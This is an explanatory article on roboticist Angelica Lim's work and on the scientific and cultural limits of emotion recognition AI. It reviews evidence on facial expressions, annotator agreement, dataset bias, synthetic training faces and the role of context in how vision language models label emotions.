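# Angelica Lim on the limits and ethics of emotion recognition AI

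## Who Angelica Lim is and what emotion recognition systems infer

Angelica Lim is a roboticist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, Canada, who builds machines that interpret faces, voices and gestures. Much of her work concerns emotion recognition, the use of computers to assign an emotion label to a person from their face, voice, body or surroundings. It is a branch of affective computing, the study of machines that detect, interpret or express emotion. Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals of what a person feels, and engineers who build emotion recognition systems take a position in that disagreement, even if unintentionally. Lim builds these systems and, with co-authors, publishes evidence of where they fail.

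Lim received her doctorate in informatics from Kyoto University in 2014, according to Simon Fraser University's page *Angelica Lim*. There she explored an old suggestion that emotion has the same underlying form in speech, music and movement. In *The DESIRE Model*, Lim, Ogata and Okuno described a system that measured the speed, intensity, regularity and extent of an emotional human voice and used these four quantities to generate gestures for the robot NAO. In *The MEI Robot*, Lim and Okuno (2014) trained a controller on voice alone and used it to recognise and express emotion in gesture and gait as well. Lim later led the Emotion and Expressivity teams for the humanoid robot Pepper at SoftBank Robotics, according to the notice of her talk *Multimodal Social Signal Processing for Human-Robot Interaction*. She now directs the ROSIE Lab (Robots with Social Intelligence and Empathy) at Simon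 Fraser. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025, and its profile *Angelica Lim* lists facial expressions, body gestures and speech prosody among the things she models.

Lim told Brooks (2026), in *How Angelica Lim is building robots that understand us*, that her aim is "making machines that can interpret how we communicate". Even a single smile is hard for a machine to interpret, and the web page of Simon Fraser University's *Robots with Social Intelligence and Empathy (ROSIE) Lab* lists among its research questions whether a robot could understand all the different meanings of a smile.

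### From a smile to a label

Suppose a camera films a woman smiling as she unwraps a present in front of the friend who gave it to her. Each frame of the recording is a grid of pixel values. Software then finds the face and, in many systems, cuts away everything else. The 2024 experiment *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* took one frame a second from each of its videos, extracted the face and gave its neural network only that. This process would remove both the present and the friend from the woman's video before any analysis began.

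The next step is to measure the face, which many systems do using action units, coded facial movements such as lowering the brow or wrinkling the nose. The codes come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Two of them are relevant to the woman's smile. Action unit 6 raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Coders who translate movements into emotions interpret the two together as happiness.

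Software can detect both, but imperfectly. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) includes a test of the toolkit OpenFace on 24,600 images that experienced coders had marked by hand. OpenFace was right about action unit 12 in roughly 89% of the images and about action unit 6 in 86%. However, its F1 score for action unit 6 was only about 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds. The low score matters because many people rely on raised cheeks to tell a happy smile from a polite one.

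So far the system only describes muscles. The emotion labels come from annotators, who look at recordings and choose words for them. Engineers use these labels as the ground truth for training and scoring the system. EMOTIC, a collection of 18,316 photographs showing 23,788 annotated people, has 26 emotion categories, and its annotators judge how the person in the marked box feels. In *The Many Faces of Anger*, Javadi and Lim (2021) asked annotators fluent in the relevant culture to label videos of anger and related emotions, choosing one or more options from 6 labels and 13 emojis.

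Training adjusts the system's internal numbers in many small steps, each bringing its output closer to the annotators' labels. Given the woman's smile, the trained system outputs a label, most likely "happiness". Some recent systems need no explicit action units. A vision language model, for example, takes in a whole image with a written question and answers in words. But its answers are still checked against labels that onlookers chose.

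### Felt and apparent emotion

None of those onlookers asked the woman anything. How much this matters depends on what an emotion is. In *Robots grow up* (2016), a Robohub essay for general readers, Lim wrote that many researchers define emotion as a reaction to an event, with five simultaneous components: expression, physiological state, subjective feeling, cognitive processing and action. In her example of an injury, she yelps, her heart pumps faster, she feels afraid, she tells herself not to panic, and she picks up the phone to call for help.

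The woman's reaction to the present can be divided up in the same way. Her smile is expression. Her pulse may have quickened, which is physiological state, and an ordinary camera measures that poorly. She may feel let down because she already owns the thing, and she may be thinking that her friend is watching. She says thank you and puts the present on the table, which is action. The video records her expression and the visible part of her action, but not her feeling or thought, so any statement about those is an inference.

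*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment almost exactly like this scene. Preschool children finished a task, expecting a gift, and received a beautifully wrapped package containing something like broken sunglasses. Facing the adult who had given it to them, the children raised their lip corners and cheeks and said thank you. They also kept their eyes down, slumped their shoulders and said negative things about the object. A system that infers happiness from action units 6 and 12, the raised cheeks and lip corners, would have classified them as happy.

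Felt emotion is what a person actually experiences, while apparent emotion is what observers attribute to the person from what they can see or hear. In *Contextual Emotion Recognition using Large Vision Language Models* (Etesam, Yalçın and colleagues, 2024), Lim and her co-authors tested several models on EMOTIC and stated that they "do not claim to perform felt emotion recognition", only recognition of apparent emotion as labelers perceive it. But such systems are worded as if they recognized felt emotion. The paper's prompt, for example, told the models to pick the labels that the person "is feeling", and a user who sees only the output has no reason to read it as a prediction of what observers would say.

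A high accuracy score may therefore mean only that a system agrees with its annotators. Suppose a system matches the annotators' label 90% of the time, and the annotators are right about the felt emotion 60% of the time. The system is then right about the felt emotion in between 50% and 70% of cases, depending on how the two sets of errors overlap. The advertised accuracy would still be 90%. The 60% is invented here because onlookers' labels alone can't establish how often annotators are right. Measuring that would require separate evidence of what the people in the pictures felt.

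The number of emotions assigned to a person in EMOTIC depends heavily on how many annotators labelled them, which has no bearing on what the person felt. One annotator labelled each person in the training set, three labelled each person in the test set and five in the validation set (a smaller portion that developers normally use for tuning). Etesam and colleagues pooled the annotators' choices, which gave each person an average of 1.96 emotions in the training set, 4.42 in the test set and 6.16 in the validation set. When they adapted the open-source model LLaVA on the training set, it learned to offer few labels, and on the test set it reached a precision of 54% but a recall of only 17%. When they adapted it on the validation set instead, its precision was 33% and its recall 43%. They attributed the low recall to the mismatch in the number of annotators between the training and test sets.

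Onlookers' labels are hard to replace with the truth about what people feel. In their review, Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure, whether of heart rate, sweating or brain activity, that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. Researchers instead ask people what they feel, ask observers, or stipulate that a snake causes fear. Self-report comes closest to felt emotion, but people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise readers of emotion research to read "accuracy" as "agreement".

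### Two theories of emotion

If faces displayed feelings dependably, the gap between felt and apparent emotion would be small, and agreement among annotators would be good evidence of feeling. This is roughly what the basic emotion view implies. It holds that a few emotions, usually listed as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, have characteristic expressions shared by all cultures. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, explain that if emotions are genetically hardwired and the face genuinely displays them, recognition does not depend on who is looking. They add that developers of several automatic tools have taken the link between emotion and expression for granted. On the social constructivist view, by contrast, people learn from their society how to express and read emotion, so observers who have learned differently may read the same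 smile differently.

Ekman supplied the best-known evidence for the basic emotion view. He and the psychologist Carroll Izard, working separately, showed photographs of faces to people in literate Western and Eastern cultures, and both found high agreement about which emotion word fitted which face. Ekman (1993) recalled that Izard still found agreement for most emotions when people chose their own words. But everyone in these studies could have learned the expressions from the same films and magazines, so Ekman and Friesen went to New Guinea to study a preliterate people with minimal exposure to literate cultures. They told each participant a story, showed three faces and asked which one fitted. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reprints the stories. In the one for sadness, a child or mother has died and the person feels very sad. In the one for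 fear, someone sits alone in a house without a knife, axe or bow while a wild pig stands in the doorway. The participants' choices supported the view that the expressions are universal, and Ekman (1972), in *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, told his military sponsors that research in seven cultures had "conclusively settled a controversial issue".

The New Guinea result counts against the idea that film and print alone teach people to pair faces with emotions, but the method makes the expected answer easier to pick. Someone who hears a sad story and sees one smiling face among the three can rule out the smile just by telling pleasant from unpleasant, and the sadness story even names the emotion. Barrett and colleagues report that agreement generally falls when people may describe a face in their own words. With less constraining methods, *Emotion Perception in Hadza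 Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. However people are asked to judge photographs, their answers measure apparent emotion. They show which face people expect a bereaved mother to make, but not which faces bereaved mothers actually make. Ekman knew this, and also filmed Japanese and American viewers of stressful films to record their spontaneous expressions.

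In her essay, Lim presents Ekman's theory but notes that universal emotions are "still hotly debated". She leans towards the view that emotions are at least partly learned, citing some cross-cultural findings. In her own experiments, people acted as caregivers to a robot in "distress", for example from a hot motor or a low battery. If they said "poor robot" in a slow, sorrowful voice, the robot later expressed distress in a way that resembled sadness, and if they scolded it, it used the abrupt patterns of anger. The experiments show that a learner can acquire emotional expression in this way, but not whether children do.

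### The 2019 review and the replies to it

For scientific criticism, Lim's papers cite the review by Barrett and colleagues, five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. Etesam and colleagues cite it to support the statement that emotion recognition systems still perform poorly, but the review makes a more fundamental argument than that.

Barrett and colleagues call it a reverse inference when someone sees the woman smile and concludes that she is happy. This inference requires the probability of happiness given a smile, p(happiness | smile). They set four conditions for trusting it. Happy people must smile often (reliability). People who are not happy must rarely smile (specificity). Both patterns must hold across studies and populations (generalizability). There must also be independent evidence that the smilers were happy (validity), a condition that studies almost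 never address.

The review's evidence on reliability comes from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range from 11% to 35% across the emotions. Under the review's thresholds, 20% to 39% is weak evidence and 70% or more is strong. To assess specificity, one also needs to know how often people make the face without feeling the emotion, which most studies do not report. Without that rate, one cannot tell how well a smile indicates happiness. In a made-up example, people are happy in one moment out of five and smile in 35% of those moments. If they also smile in 10% of their other moments, a smile indicates happiness 47% of the time. If they smile in only 2% of their other moments, the figure is 81%.

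The existing examples are not encouraging. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks. Interaction with an audience predicted this smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they conclude that the link is too loose and too dependent on context (the place, the event, the other people present) to diagnose emotions from faces: "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". They write that commercial systems detect facial movements rather than emotional expressions, and that better algorithms will not fix this if they still analyze only the face. They want the research to continue, with many measurements of the same person in many situations.

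In a commentary summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy, of the University of British Columbia, and her co-authors replied in defence of emotional expression. They accepted that expressions do not match six categories one to one, and proposed measuring voice, head and body along with the face. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, put the average co-occurrence of an emotion with its full predicted expression at 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions counted too, and the correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted signals. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*,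 drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

The disagreement is mostly about which standard to apply. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for the theory that emotions and faces are connected. But it also means that differences in one account for only about 9% of the differences in the other, which is very little to go on when a machine has to label the emotion of a particular woman holding a present. Emotion recognition should be judged by how well it can label individual people, so the critics have the stronger case.

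Newer work has not overturned this, though it suggests that looking for six fixed expressions was a mistake. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed their faces in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise were expressed with even moderate reliability and specificity, so the smile is one of the easier cases. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, the 2024 experiment across North America, Europe and Japan, analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression linked to differences in emotional experience. Faces evidently carry more information than the six-emotion scheme extracts, but a real pattern across tens of thousands of videos may still not reveal what a particular smile means.

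## How culture and training data limit emotion recognition

In her Robohub essay, Lim argues that people partly learn how to express emotion. Her cross-cultural evidence includes a study in which Asian Canadians preferred smiles at 20 to 60% intensity, while European Canadians preferred them at 80 to 100%. If the woman with the present smiled at half intensity, the Asian Canadians would find her smile about right and the European Canadians would find it weak. A system trained on the European Canadians' labels might not detect happiness in it. However, the study measured which smiles people like, which may differ from how they smile when they are happy.

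Lim also cites the Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai, who found that Western cultures associate feeling good with excited states such as elation, and Eastern cultures with calm ones. Similarly, according to the later review *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (SIAs are socially interactive agents, such as robots and virtual characters), Western societies commonly associate broad smiles with intelligence and competence, but in Eastern cultures the same smiles may suggest naivety or incompetence.

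The essay's evidence on early care is less direct. People who grew up in Eastern European orphanages with little attention from caregivers later had difficulty matching faces to happy, sad and fearful scenarios, though they could match angry ones. This suggests that early experience matters for reading faces, but severe neglect is very different from ordinary cultural differences.

Lim's robot experiment cannot show how much of human expression is learned, because she built the robot to learn its expressions from caregivers, whereas human infants may be born with some. To find out how culture affects facial expressions, researchers have to compare people from different cultures.

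### Contempt, anger and disgust in three cultures

Hughson, Javadi and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Culture on Negative Emotion Expressions in the Wild*, made such a comparison in Lim's laboratory. They collected 257 YouTube clips of contempt, anger and disgust, each 1 to 11 seconds long. Of these, 108 were North American, 75 Persian and 74 Filipino. North American culture ranks high on individualism, Persian culture in the middle and Filipino culture low. Individualism is the degree to which people put themselves and their immediate family before the wider group. Three annotators from each culture labelled that culture's clips, and a label counted as ground truth if at least two of them agreed.

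OpenFace then measured 16 action units in every frame, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Hughson and colleagues used these measurements to train a separate support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into categories, on each culture's clips. They tested each one on held-out clips from the same culture and on clips from the other two. They balanced the three emotions, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

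| Training clips | North American test clips | Persian test clips | Filipino test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 66% | 40% | 36% |
| Persian | 47% | 37% | 40% |
| Filipino | 36% | 30% | 39% |

When each classifier was tested on its own culture, the North American one was right twice as often as chance, while the Persian and Filipino ones barely beat chance. The Filipino classifier was even less informative than its 39% accuracy suggests, because it output "anger" more often when annotators saw disgust (72%) than when they saw anger (55%). It also output "anger" for 51% of the contempt.

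The annotators also had trouble agreeing on the Persian and Filipino clips. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.83 for the North American clips, 0.59 for the Persian and 0.40 for the Filipino. Inconsistent labels are hard for a classifier to learn from, so they may account for some of the poor accuracy.

Hughson and colleagues suggest that people in more collectivist cultures suppress negative emotions to maintain harmony, which would make their expressions weaker and more alike. They also suggest that important signals lie outside the face. Filipino disgust included looking away, but the researchers had left out gaze, and a Persian annotator told them that hand gestures matter in these displays because they show that the speaker is referring to someone else. The agreement scores favour this second explanation, at least for the Persian clips. Viewers agreed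 well above chance, so the clips contained cues that distinguished the emotions, but the classifier could not extract them from 16 action units.

The clips differed for reasons other than culture, so neither explanation is needed. Most of the North American clips came from vlogs, reality television and talk shows, whereas the Persian and Filipino ones came mainly from scripted series and films. The North American clips also showed more physical disgust, such as reactions to unpleasant food, while the Persian and Filipino clips more often showed moral disgust at a person. People typically wrinkle their noses at bad food, and the North American classifier got disgust right more often than any other emotion, at 72%. It might have done much worse with North Americans who were disgusted by each other's behaviour. Hughson and colleagues acknowledge both differences.

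The statistics are also weaker than they look. Hughson and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce, and found significant cultural differences in every action unit they compared. For the lowered brow in contempt, the test had 8,573 observations, but these were single frames from at most 97 clips, and neighbouring frames of one face give almost the same measurement. A few very expressive people could therefore produce a statistically significant difference between cultures. The researchers also held out only about a quarter of the clips to test accuracy, between 14 and 27 per culture, so a difference such as 37% against 40% could be due to a single clip.

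They conclude that developers must consider culture when they train emotion recognition systems, and say that the two collectivist cultures did best with North American training data. But by their own figures, North American training gave 36% on the Filipino clips, lower than Filipino training (39%) or Persian training (40%). Another figure is uncertain. The article gives 36% for Filipino training tested on North American clips, but Hughson's master's thesis, *Culture and Ambience* (2022), which Lim supervised, gives 46%.

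Training on data from the same culture barely improved results on the Persian and Filipino clips, which is a bigger problem for the conclusion. If mismatched training data were the main obstacle, those results should have improved considerably. The study better supports the more modest claim that a system can do tolerably well on one set of North American clips and be close to useless on clips from elsewhere, a gap that the 66% figure alone does not reveal.

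### Several kinds of anger

Low agreement might also mean that the annotators had too few words to choose from. Javadi and Lim therefore divided anger into six labels: contemptuous, annoyed, angry, hateful, furious and disgusted. Alongside these they offered emojis, which do not require precise knowledge of English emotion words. They used 97 Persian and 104 North American clips. Ten people from each culture each labelled half of that culture's clips, without sound, so every clip had five judgements.

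Agreement among annotators was still low with the finer labels. On another measure with the same scale, it was 0.252 for the North American clips and 0.076 for the Persian clips. Javadi and Lim note that unbalanced labels can distort this measure. They also did not aim for perfect agreement, and they treat the spread of annotators' answers as the ground truth for an ambiguous clip. Even so, 0.076 is very close to the level expected from random choices. Language may be part of the reason, since the Persian speakers chose among English words, which may have had less emotional force for them.

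The labels also confirmed that "disgust" had two meanings. Persian annotators tended to choose it together with hatred and contempt, while in the North American data it correlated negatively with both. Javadi and Lim removed disgust before training their classifiers, and added gaze and head rotation to the action units. With the emotion words as labels, the better of their two models had an F1 score of 0.42 on North American clips and 0.40 on Persian clips when scored by clip, and 0.42 and 0.31 when scored by frame.

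The gap between the cultures almost disappears at the clip level. This would be expected if food disgust had inflated the North American result in the three-culture study, or if gaze carries some of the missing information. But the labels and models also differed, and the test set had only about 15 clips, so the comparison is only suggestive. With emojis as labels, the Persian score was sometimes slightly higher than the North American one, though every score was about 0.3 or lower. Training on clips from both cultures usually did not help.

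Javadi and Lim had trouble getting data. They could not choose annotators by culture on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, so they built their own website and recruited through social media. Videos of people reacting to things, which are plentiful in English, hardly exist in Persian. They also collected Filipino clips but dropped them because they had too few annotators.

### Simulated faces

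When recordings of a group are scarce, researchers can try to create synthetic ones. In *Towards Inclusive HRI* (human-robot interaction, 2022), Akhyani, Abbasi and colleagues, including Lim, did this for confusion, which people often show to robots, and for anger and disgust, which are easy to mistake for it. They found 123 suitable real clips, 41 per expression, but only 26 of the 123 showed non-Caucasian people. They then created 24 simulated adults, balanced by gender, with Caucasian, Black, Asian or Hispanic appearances. Each performed 21 short animations, seven per expression, and the software rendered every performance from nine angles, producing 4,536 synthetic clips.

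Their network converts each frame into a set of facial features, using a component that other researchers had trained to recognise faces, and then classifies the sequence of frames. Trained on real clips alone, it was 74% accurate. When Akhyani and colleagues trained it on synthetic clips first and then on real ones, accuracy rose to 89%, the best result for that method. A version that took in longer stretches of video improved from 77% to 94% when they mixed real clips with a changing selection of synthetic ones. Pretraining on synthetic clips also raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on 150 clips of anger and disgust from an outside collection. Synthetic faces can evidently make up for some of the shortage of real ones.

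The evidence that synthetic data reduces racial bias is much weaker. Akhyani and colleagues set aside one test fold of 25 clips from underrepresented groups, so each clip counts for 4 percentage points. The largest gain they report on this fold, from 64% to 88%, amounts to six clips. That gain also combines the effects of adding synthetic data and letting the face-recognition component adjust during training. In every version they tested, synthetic data by itself added 8 points, or two clips. Before training on synthetic data, the model that later reached 89% had no gap to close, since it scored 80% on this fold and 74% overall.

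The simulated people differ in appearance but share the same expressions, so a simulated Black woman and a simulated Asian man look confused in the same ways. Akhyani and colleagues designed the animations by hand after inspecting the real clips, most of which showed Caucasians, and an annotator of Canadian culture checked them. The simulated clips can usefully teach a network to ignore skin colour and face shape, but not how people in Manila or Tehran show confusion. Using them to teach that would assume that everyone shows confusion with the same movements, which the social constructivist view disputes.

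### Who appears in the training data

Much larger collections are unbalanced too. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a system trained on FER-2013 and CK+, two widely used collections of facial expressions. The images had no demographic labels, so the researchers could not check whether the system worked equally well for different groups. When they estimated race with software, they found a substantial skew towards Caucasian faces.

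Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, sampled about 380 images from each of two other popular datasets, AffectNet and RAF-DB. Only 4% of these images showed people with the darkest skin tones. By their criteria, about 41% were posed, although both datasets are supposed to show expressions "in the wild". They then tested two models, one trained on each dataset, on FairFace, a collection with more balanced race labels. When the models gave a face a negative label, such as anger or sadness, the person was smiling in 23% of cases for White faces, 33% for Black faces, 36% for East Asian faces and 38% for Southeast Asian faces.

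These figures are worrying, but Khan and Stinson calculated them only from faces that the models had already labelled negative. The share of smiles among those faces depends partly on how many people in each group were smiling, so it is not an error rate. A direct test would take equally smiling faces from every group and count how often the models labelled them angry.

Developers of image generators use even larger collections. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) analysed 79,902 faces from one such collection, which contains billions of captioned images. Their software classed 50 to 60% of the faces as White, and it found anger more often in men and happiness more often in women. Some of this difference between men and women may come from the software, because its emotion classifier was trained on earlier expression datasets and is right only 66% of the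 time on a standard test.

### Cultural gaps in recent models

The largest recent comparison found a smaller gap than Lim and her co-authors did. Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) assembled 23,934 clips of African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian people for *Beyond Universality*. When they trained a separate model for each group, average recall across seven expressions ranged from 58.3% for South Asian clips to 63.1% for Caucasian ones. A single model for all four groups reached 54.2% without any information about the groups, and 61.7% when given a profile of the action units typical of each group.

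Singh and colleagues call the groups cultures, but they used two annotators and face-analysis software to sort the clips by people's appearance. A Black Londoner and a Nigerian in Lagos would both count as African. The Caucasian and East Asian clips came from DFEW, an existing collection of film clips, and the others came from YouTube. The mix of emotion labels also differs by group, with surprise making up 14% of the Caucasian clips but only 4% of the African ones. A model with information about a clip's group therefore also has information about its source and likely labels.

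The source cannot account for the whole improvement, because the profiles also added 10.8 points on DFEW alone. But 5.8 of those points came from a single profile averaged over all the groups, which contains no information specific to any of them. The remaining 5 points are the better estimate of what group information contributes, though they may reflect the mix of labels as much as the way people move their faces.

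General-purpose vision language models still do badly on the emotions that Hughson and colleagues chose. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), most models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time, but all except Gemini 2.5 Pro failed completely on contempt, and its accuracy was only 20%. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* also reports a strong bias towards "happy", and F1 scores below 0.1 for anger, fear and disgust in three models on its hardest dataset. These results compare emotions rather than cultures, but they mean that if cultures differ most in how they show negative emotions, a good overall score could hide the difference.

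People within one culture also disagree a great deal. *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), a study Lim co-authored, asked 203 people at a North American university to act out 40 emojis on video. The researchers transferred the movements to synthetic faces to protect privacy, and 1,242 other people, also from a North American university and on average 20 years old, judged the 2,111 resulting clips. Their agreement on the best label was only 0.305 on the measure Javadi and Lim had used. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show a cultural difference, though the drop to 0.076 for the Persian clips still needs explaining.

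In tests that Azari and colleagues ran in July and August 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the label that people rated highest for only 43.5% of the clips, and GPT-5.6-Terra, run without reasoning, for 42.7%. The researchers propose also scoring models on how well they reproduce the whole spread of human answers. A system built that way could report that many viewers see annoyance in a face and some see fatigue, which describes apparent emotion more accurately than a single label. But the answers would still come from young North Americans, and the researchers leave the effect of a face's apparent ethnicity to future work.

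To separate the effect of culture from the other factors that have varied with it, researchers would need to record people in several countries reacting to the same events and have annotators from each country label all the recordings. Hughson and colleagues proposed this kind of cross-labelling in 2021, but none of the newer datasets described above includes it.

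## What faces, bodies and voices show without context

Most emotion recognition systems can output only labels that their designers chose in advance, often the six basic emotions. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) describes these six categories as "mostly irrelevant" to robots that talk to strangers. It adds that Pepper, the humanoid robot Lim once worked on, recognises them only partially and from posed expressions. Saheb Jam, Rhim and Lim (2021), in *Developing a Data-Driven Categorical Taxonomy of Emotional Expressions*, started instead from recordings of people talking to Pepper and looked for labels that fitted them.

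### Twenty-eight social signals

The recordings came from a dataset Lim helped create. Pepper stood in a public space in France, where people could walk up, talk to it about a favourite book or film, and leave when they liked. Saheb Jam and colleagues kept 27 of the 54 public recordings, mainly those in which people finished the conversation. They cut these into clips of under ten seconds and drew up to three at random from each recording, for a total of 61.

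Two researchers then labelled every clip with up to five emojis from the full Unicode set, which has about 150 faces and gestures, and used 29 between them. For each clip, ten online annotators in Canada watched without sound and picked the emoji from those 29 that best matched what the person was expressing. They used every emoji except the waving hand, leaving 28 social signals.

Slight smiles and neutral faces were the most common. Saheb Jam and colleagues also found a relatively large number of sceptical expressions. In a master's thesis of the same title, which Lim supervised, Saheb Jam (2021) reports that confusion was common too, possibly because most people were meeting the robot for the first time. Neither scepticism nor confusion is a basic emotion. The researchers also sorted the smiles into genuine, polite, fake and embarrassed ones. A robot that recorded all four as happiness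 would wrongly classify an embarrassed visitor as satisfied. Akhyani and colleagues later noted that prototypical sadness and fear, two of the six basic emotions, did not appear in these encounters.

The figure of 28 includes every emoji that an annotator chose even once in 610 judgements, so it does not mean that viewers can tell 28 signals apart. Agreement was 0.123, not far above chance, and rose to 0.26 when the researchers merged similar emojis into broad classes such as "smile" and "worried". They had also excluded people who walked away from the robot early, who may have been the most bored or annoyed. The study is good evidence that six labels are too few, but it doesn't show how many a robot needs.

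For the thesis, Saheb Jam also asked 28 people what the emojis meant. They chose from a wheel of emotion words and a few additions, such as "skeptical" and "thinking". For 17 of the 29 emojis, more than half of the answers fell into one broad category, which was joy in ten cases. Answers for seven others split mainly between two categories, and answers for the remaining five were more scattered. For one emoji, 33% chose a word for anger and 41% chose "skeptical" or "disbelieving". Saheb Jam concludes that a facial expression alone can leave the emotion unclear, and that speech or context could help clarify it. Real faces are probably harder to interpret, since artists design emojis to be understood at a glance.

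### Removing people and places from a caption

In *Contextual Emotion Estimation from Image Captions* (2023), Yang, Srivastava and colleagues, including Lim, tested how much context helps by turning photographs into text, so they could delete one kind of information at a time. They produced 360 captions, each about one person, from 331 photographs in EMOTIC. They used 13 labels, all negative, including anger, embarrassment and fatigue, because existing systems did worst on negative emotions.

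Two members of the team described each person by ticking items on a list of 222 physical signals, such as crossed arms or a downturned mouth. The list came partly from a thesaurus of body language for fiction writers and partly from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. The pair then typed in what other people were doing and where the scene took place, and software assembled the answers into sentences. In one caption, an airline passenger named Sean raises his eyebrows and looks sideways while a child behind him kicks his seat. The pair also agreed on the emotion label, which for Sean was annoyance.

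GPT-3.5 received only the text and had to choose one of the 13 labels. The researchers ran it ten times on each caption and kept the most frequent answer. It matched the annotators' label for 39% of the full captions, compared with 7% by chance. Accuracy fell to 34% when the researchers removed social interactions and to 32% when they removed the surroundings instead. These drops of about 18 and 25 captions out of 360 differ by only about seven captions, too few to establish that surroundings matter more than social interactions.

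Context mattered much more for some emotions than for others. GPT-3.5 identified 11 of the 14 embarrassed people from full captions but 7 when the captions left out social interactions. For physical pain, it identified 19 of 30 people from full captions, 12 without interactions and 9 without surroundings. One caption described a man frowning and rubbing his back on a bed with medication beside him. When the caption left out the bed and medication, the model's answer changed from physical pain to disapproval. Results for disapproval hardly changed, perhaps because gestures such as a thumbs down or a pointed finger are clear enough without context.

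In another photograph, a man smiles while eating in a cinema as one customer looks at him sideways and another stares. GPT-3.5 predicted embarrassment from the full caption. When the researchers removed the two customers from the caption but kept the man's smile, it predicted happiness, which was not among the 13 options.

Context can also be misleading. One caption described a security guard carrying a man out of a stadium, and GPT-3.5 predicted fear. Without the guard, the caption mentioned only a man at a sports game, with no facial or bodily signals, and the prediction became excitement. This was a guess based on how people at sports games usually feel, and it would have been the same for a supporter whose team was losing badly.

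Yang and colleagues never tested the model without the face and body signals, so they cannot say how well it would have done from context alone or how much the signals contributed. They also didn't have a separate group of people judge the captions, so there is no human score to compare with the 39%.

A second problem is that the people who wrote the descriptions also chose the labels. Someone who has decided that the man in the cinema is embarrassed is more likely to mention the people staring at him. The descriptions may therefore include the annotators' interpretation as well as what the photograph shows. That would make the labels easier to recover and exaggerate the effect of deleting context. The labels also record only what people appear to feel.

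Some of the errors have more to do with word choice than perception. GPT-3.5 never gave the label "aversion", and it correctly labelled emotional suffering in only 1 of 30 cases, often giving "sadness" instead. A person who saw the same photograph might well describe it as either suffering or sadness.

### From captions to whole images

Etesam and colleagues then used EMOTIC's full test set and all 26 of its emotions, including positive ones. The face is not visible for about a quarter of the people in the set, so context is unavoidable. They compared two methods. In the first, software wrote the caption. CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, selected the person's age and gender, one of 848 actions, one of 224 settings, and any of 889 physical signals that fitted strongly. GPT-4 then inferred emotions from the resulting sentences. In the second, a vision language model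 received the photograph itself, with a red box around the person, and listed the emotions directly.

The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged so that rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 17.0 |
| Random labels, weighted by how common each one is | 19.5 |
| GPT-4 Vision, short prompt | 26.1 |
| Automatic caption, then GPT-4 | 26.7 |
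| Older neural network trained on EMOTIC | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Vision, prompt with definitions and a request for six labels | 34.5 |
| LLaVA, adapted on EMOTIC's validation set with the labels shuffled | 36.8 |

The best system scored nearly twice as high as weighted guessing, but it reproduced a person's exact set of labels only 2.9% of the time. An exact match is hard to achieve because the correct set combines the choices of three annotators. Adding definitions to the prompt and asking for six labels raised GPT-4 Vision's score by about 8 points but lowered the unadapted LLaVA's score by about 3.

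The automatic captions allowed a test missing from the 2023 study. On 1,000 images, the score was 29.7 with complete captions. Removing the action lowered it by 6 points and removing the setting by 2.4. Removing the physical signals lowered it by only 0.2, well within the margin of error.

In this test, CLIP's descriptions of physical signals added almost nothing to its descriptions of actions and settings. This doesn't mean that faces and bodies hardly matter, because the signals in these captions were often poor. CLIP described a girl grooming a dog as gripping her own throat, and a woman windsurfing as dipping her chin to her chest. The actions also included expressive behaviour such as crying, which stayed in the caption even without the physical signals.

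On a smaller set of negative emotions, GPT-4 scored 26.2 with automatic captions and 34.2 with captions written by a person, close to GPT-4 Vision's 35.8 from the images themselves. The automatic captions therefore limited the method more than GPT-4's inference from them did. CLIP alone also made mistakes. It labelled a woman on a beach as embarrassed, apparently because it associated bare skin with embarrassment, and it tended to predict surprise or fear when people raised their arms.

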